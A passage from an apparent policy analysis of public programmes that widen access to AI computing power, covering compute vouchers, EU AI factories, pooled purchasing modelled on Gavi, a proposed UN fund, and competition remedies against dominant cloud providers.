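| EU AI factories, "fast lane" | Fixed limit per project | 50,000 per project |
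| South Korean voucher | Up to $33,000 | 16,500 |
| Chinese cities' vouchers | $140,000–$280,000 | 70,000–140,000 |
| Canadian–British network | $10 million | 5 million |
| Proposed UN fund | Target of $3 billion | 1.5 billion |

In 2024 India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises chip rental and also funds data, skills and models. Approved users pay an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per chip-hour. Published totals can lag behind the programme. In June 2026 Brookings put the programme's pool at about 18,000 chips, less than half the number it already had at the end of 2025.

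One start-up, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is about 18 million chip-hours, enough to give a thousand university teams 18,000 hours each. The allocation may have been sensible, because training a large model requires many chips at once. To judge whether the programme is fair, the public would need to know how many hours each type of user requested, received and used.

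By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 AI factories, public centres that combine supercomputers with technical support and offer free computing time to many start-ups and small companies. Applicants using the fast lane can get up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 70 chips for a month. That is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a leading one. The centres mainly serve Europe, so they do little for the countries with the least compute. The EU could learn more about unmet need by publishing how many good applications it rejects for lack of capacity.

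Vouchers can start quickly because the chips already exist. Their value depends on the price of computing, which is easy to misread. The World Bank reports that Amazon charged $98 an hour for a machine with an H100, but the machine had eight H100s, so the price was about $12 per chip-hour. Amazon cut that price by up to 44% in June 2025. A ministry that took $98 as the current hourly price of one chip would expect a $33,000 voucher to buy about 340 chip-hours, when it would buy about 4,800. Voucher programmes should therefore report the hours people obtained as well as the money spent.

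Vouchers may also subsidise the companies that already dominate, as Davies and Vipra warn. If one company had $60 million of a $100 million market and recipients spent $20 million in vouchers with it, its share would rise from 60% to 67%, so concentration would get worse even though access had improved. To avoid this, a government could reserve some vouchers for smaller suppliers, but it would have to check that they had suitable chips available.

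### Buying compute together

Countries could buy compute as a group. At the 2025 forum, Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, proposed a "Gavi for AI". Gavi is an international alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000, and Steibel said it now accounts for more than a third of the world's vaccine purchases each year. The proposed alliance would have one group to manage the money, another to specify what to buy and a third to decide how to share the compute.

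A large order could win a discount, and a cloud company might build new capacity for a customer that committed to several years. But Lau-Schindewolf argued that everyone needs more compute, including rich countries. During a shortage, a purchasing group would mainly get its members compute ahead of other buyers, unless its orders led someone to build more capacity.

Unlike vaccines, computing time also can't be stored. Suppose a group reserves 1,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour, a total of $17.5 million. If its members use only 60% of the time, each chip-hour they use costs $3.33. The group would need reliable forecasts of how many chips its members will use and when, more than a table of where the world's chips are. It would also benefit from knowing what other customers paid. Members could share their own contracts confidentially, if the terms allowed it, without helping sellers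 coordinate prices.

Gavi judges countries' eligibility mainly by income per person. A compute alliance could start similarly, using income to decide which countries could join and applications to divide computing hours among them. It could make its first purchase before there was a complete world register of computing capacity.

Some countries already share machines. Brookings describes a public computing centre in South Africa that gives computing time to researchers across southern Africa. Chatham House suggests "compute coalitions" that would pool machines and expertise, and notes that an African initiative sets its prices in local currencies. Local pricing protects a university from a sudden fall in its currency, which could otherwise double its computing bill. A shared centre can learn much of what it needs from its own records, such as how long each member's researchers wait for computing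 time.

Funding is still small compared with the need. Canada's development research agency and Britain's foreign ministry have committed $10 million to a network for fairer access, according to Digital Watch. If all of it went to renting chips, it would pay for about 570 for a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which would rent about 171,000 chips for a year. If those were H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The fund would also have to pay for skills and data, so it would rent fewer chips than that.

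Cash from governments would let the fund choose among suppliers and avoid the dependence on corporate donors that McNeil fears. If the fund accepted donated computing time, it could publish each company's share of the total and how long each donation would last. A country that received 90% of its hours from one company under a one-year offer could then plan for the end of that offer.

### Can publication weaken a dominant company?

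Publishing capacity figures is unlikely by itself to weaken a dominant cloud company, because customers also need to be able to switch and competitors need chips to offer them. If one company owns 70% of a country's rentable compute and every supplier is full, customers who learn that share still have nowhere else to go. Publishing it might even help the company, because cautious buyers could see its size as a sign of reliability. A public list of spare capacity would help small suppliers more, since customers could find them more easily.

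Competition authorities have stronger tools, and each requires different evidence. To decide on a merger, an authority needs to know the companies' shares of the particular market they compete in. No public compute register existed when the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022. To help customers switch suppliers, an authority needs to know how many already do and what it costs them. Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year. In July 2025 its inquiry group, which had collected much of its evidence confidentially, recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft under the authority's digital markets powers.

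EU law will ban charges for switching between cloud companies from January 2027. The ban should make it cheaper for a university to leave its supplier, though the university may still have to rewrite software and retrain staff. A regulator could test the ban's effect by comparing how many customers switch before and after it starts.

An authority would need figures on price and waiting time to find out whether a cloud company favours its own AI products. For example, the company's own laboratory might get 1,000 chips in two days while a competing start-up waits sixty days for the same order. A register of chips by owner would not show this difference. An authority could demand the company's booking records and, if it found unfair treatment, order the company to offer equal terms.

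Published figures can strengthen such powers by helping outsiders to use them. A 1975 US law requires banks to publish data on their mortgage lending, which community groups have used to press for fairer treatment of their neighbourhoods. A 1977 law requires regulators to consider how well a bank serves its local communities when deciding whether to let it merge with another, so community groups could take the published data to regulators who could block the merger. If governments attached similar conditions to cloud mergers or data centre subsidies, universities could use published figures on chip-hours to argue that a company had not met them.
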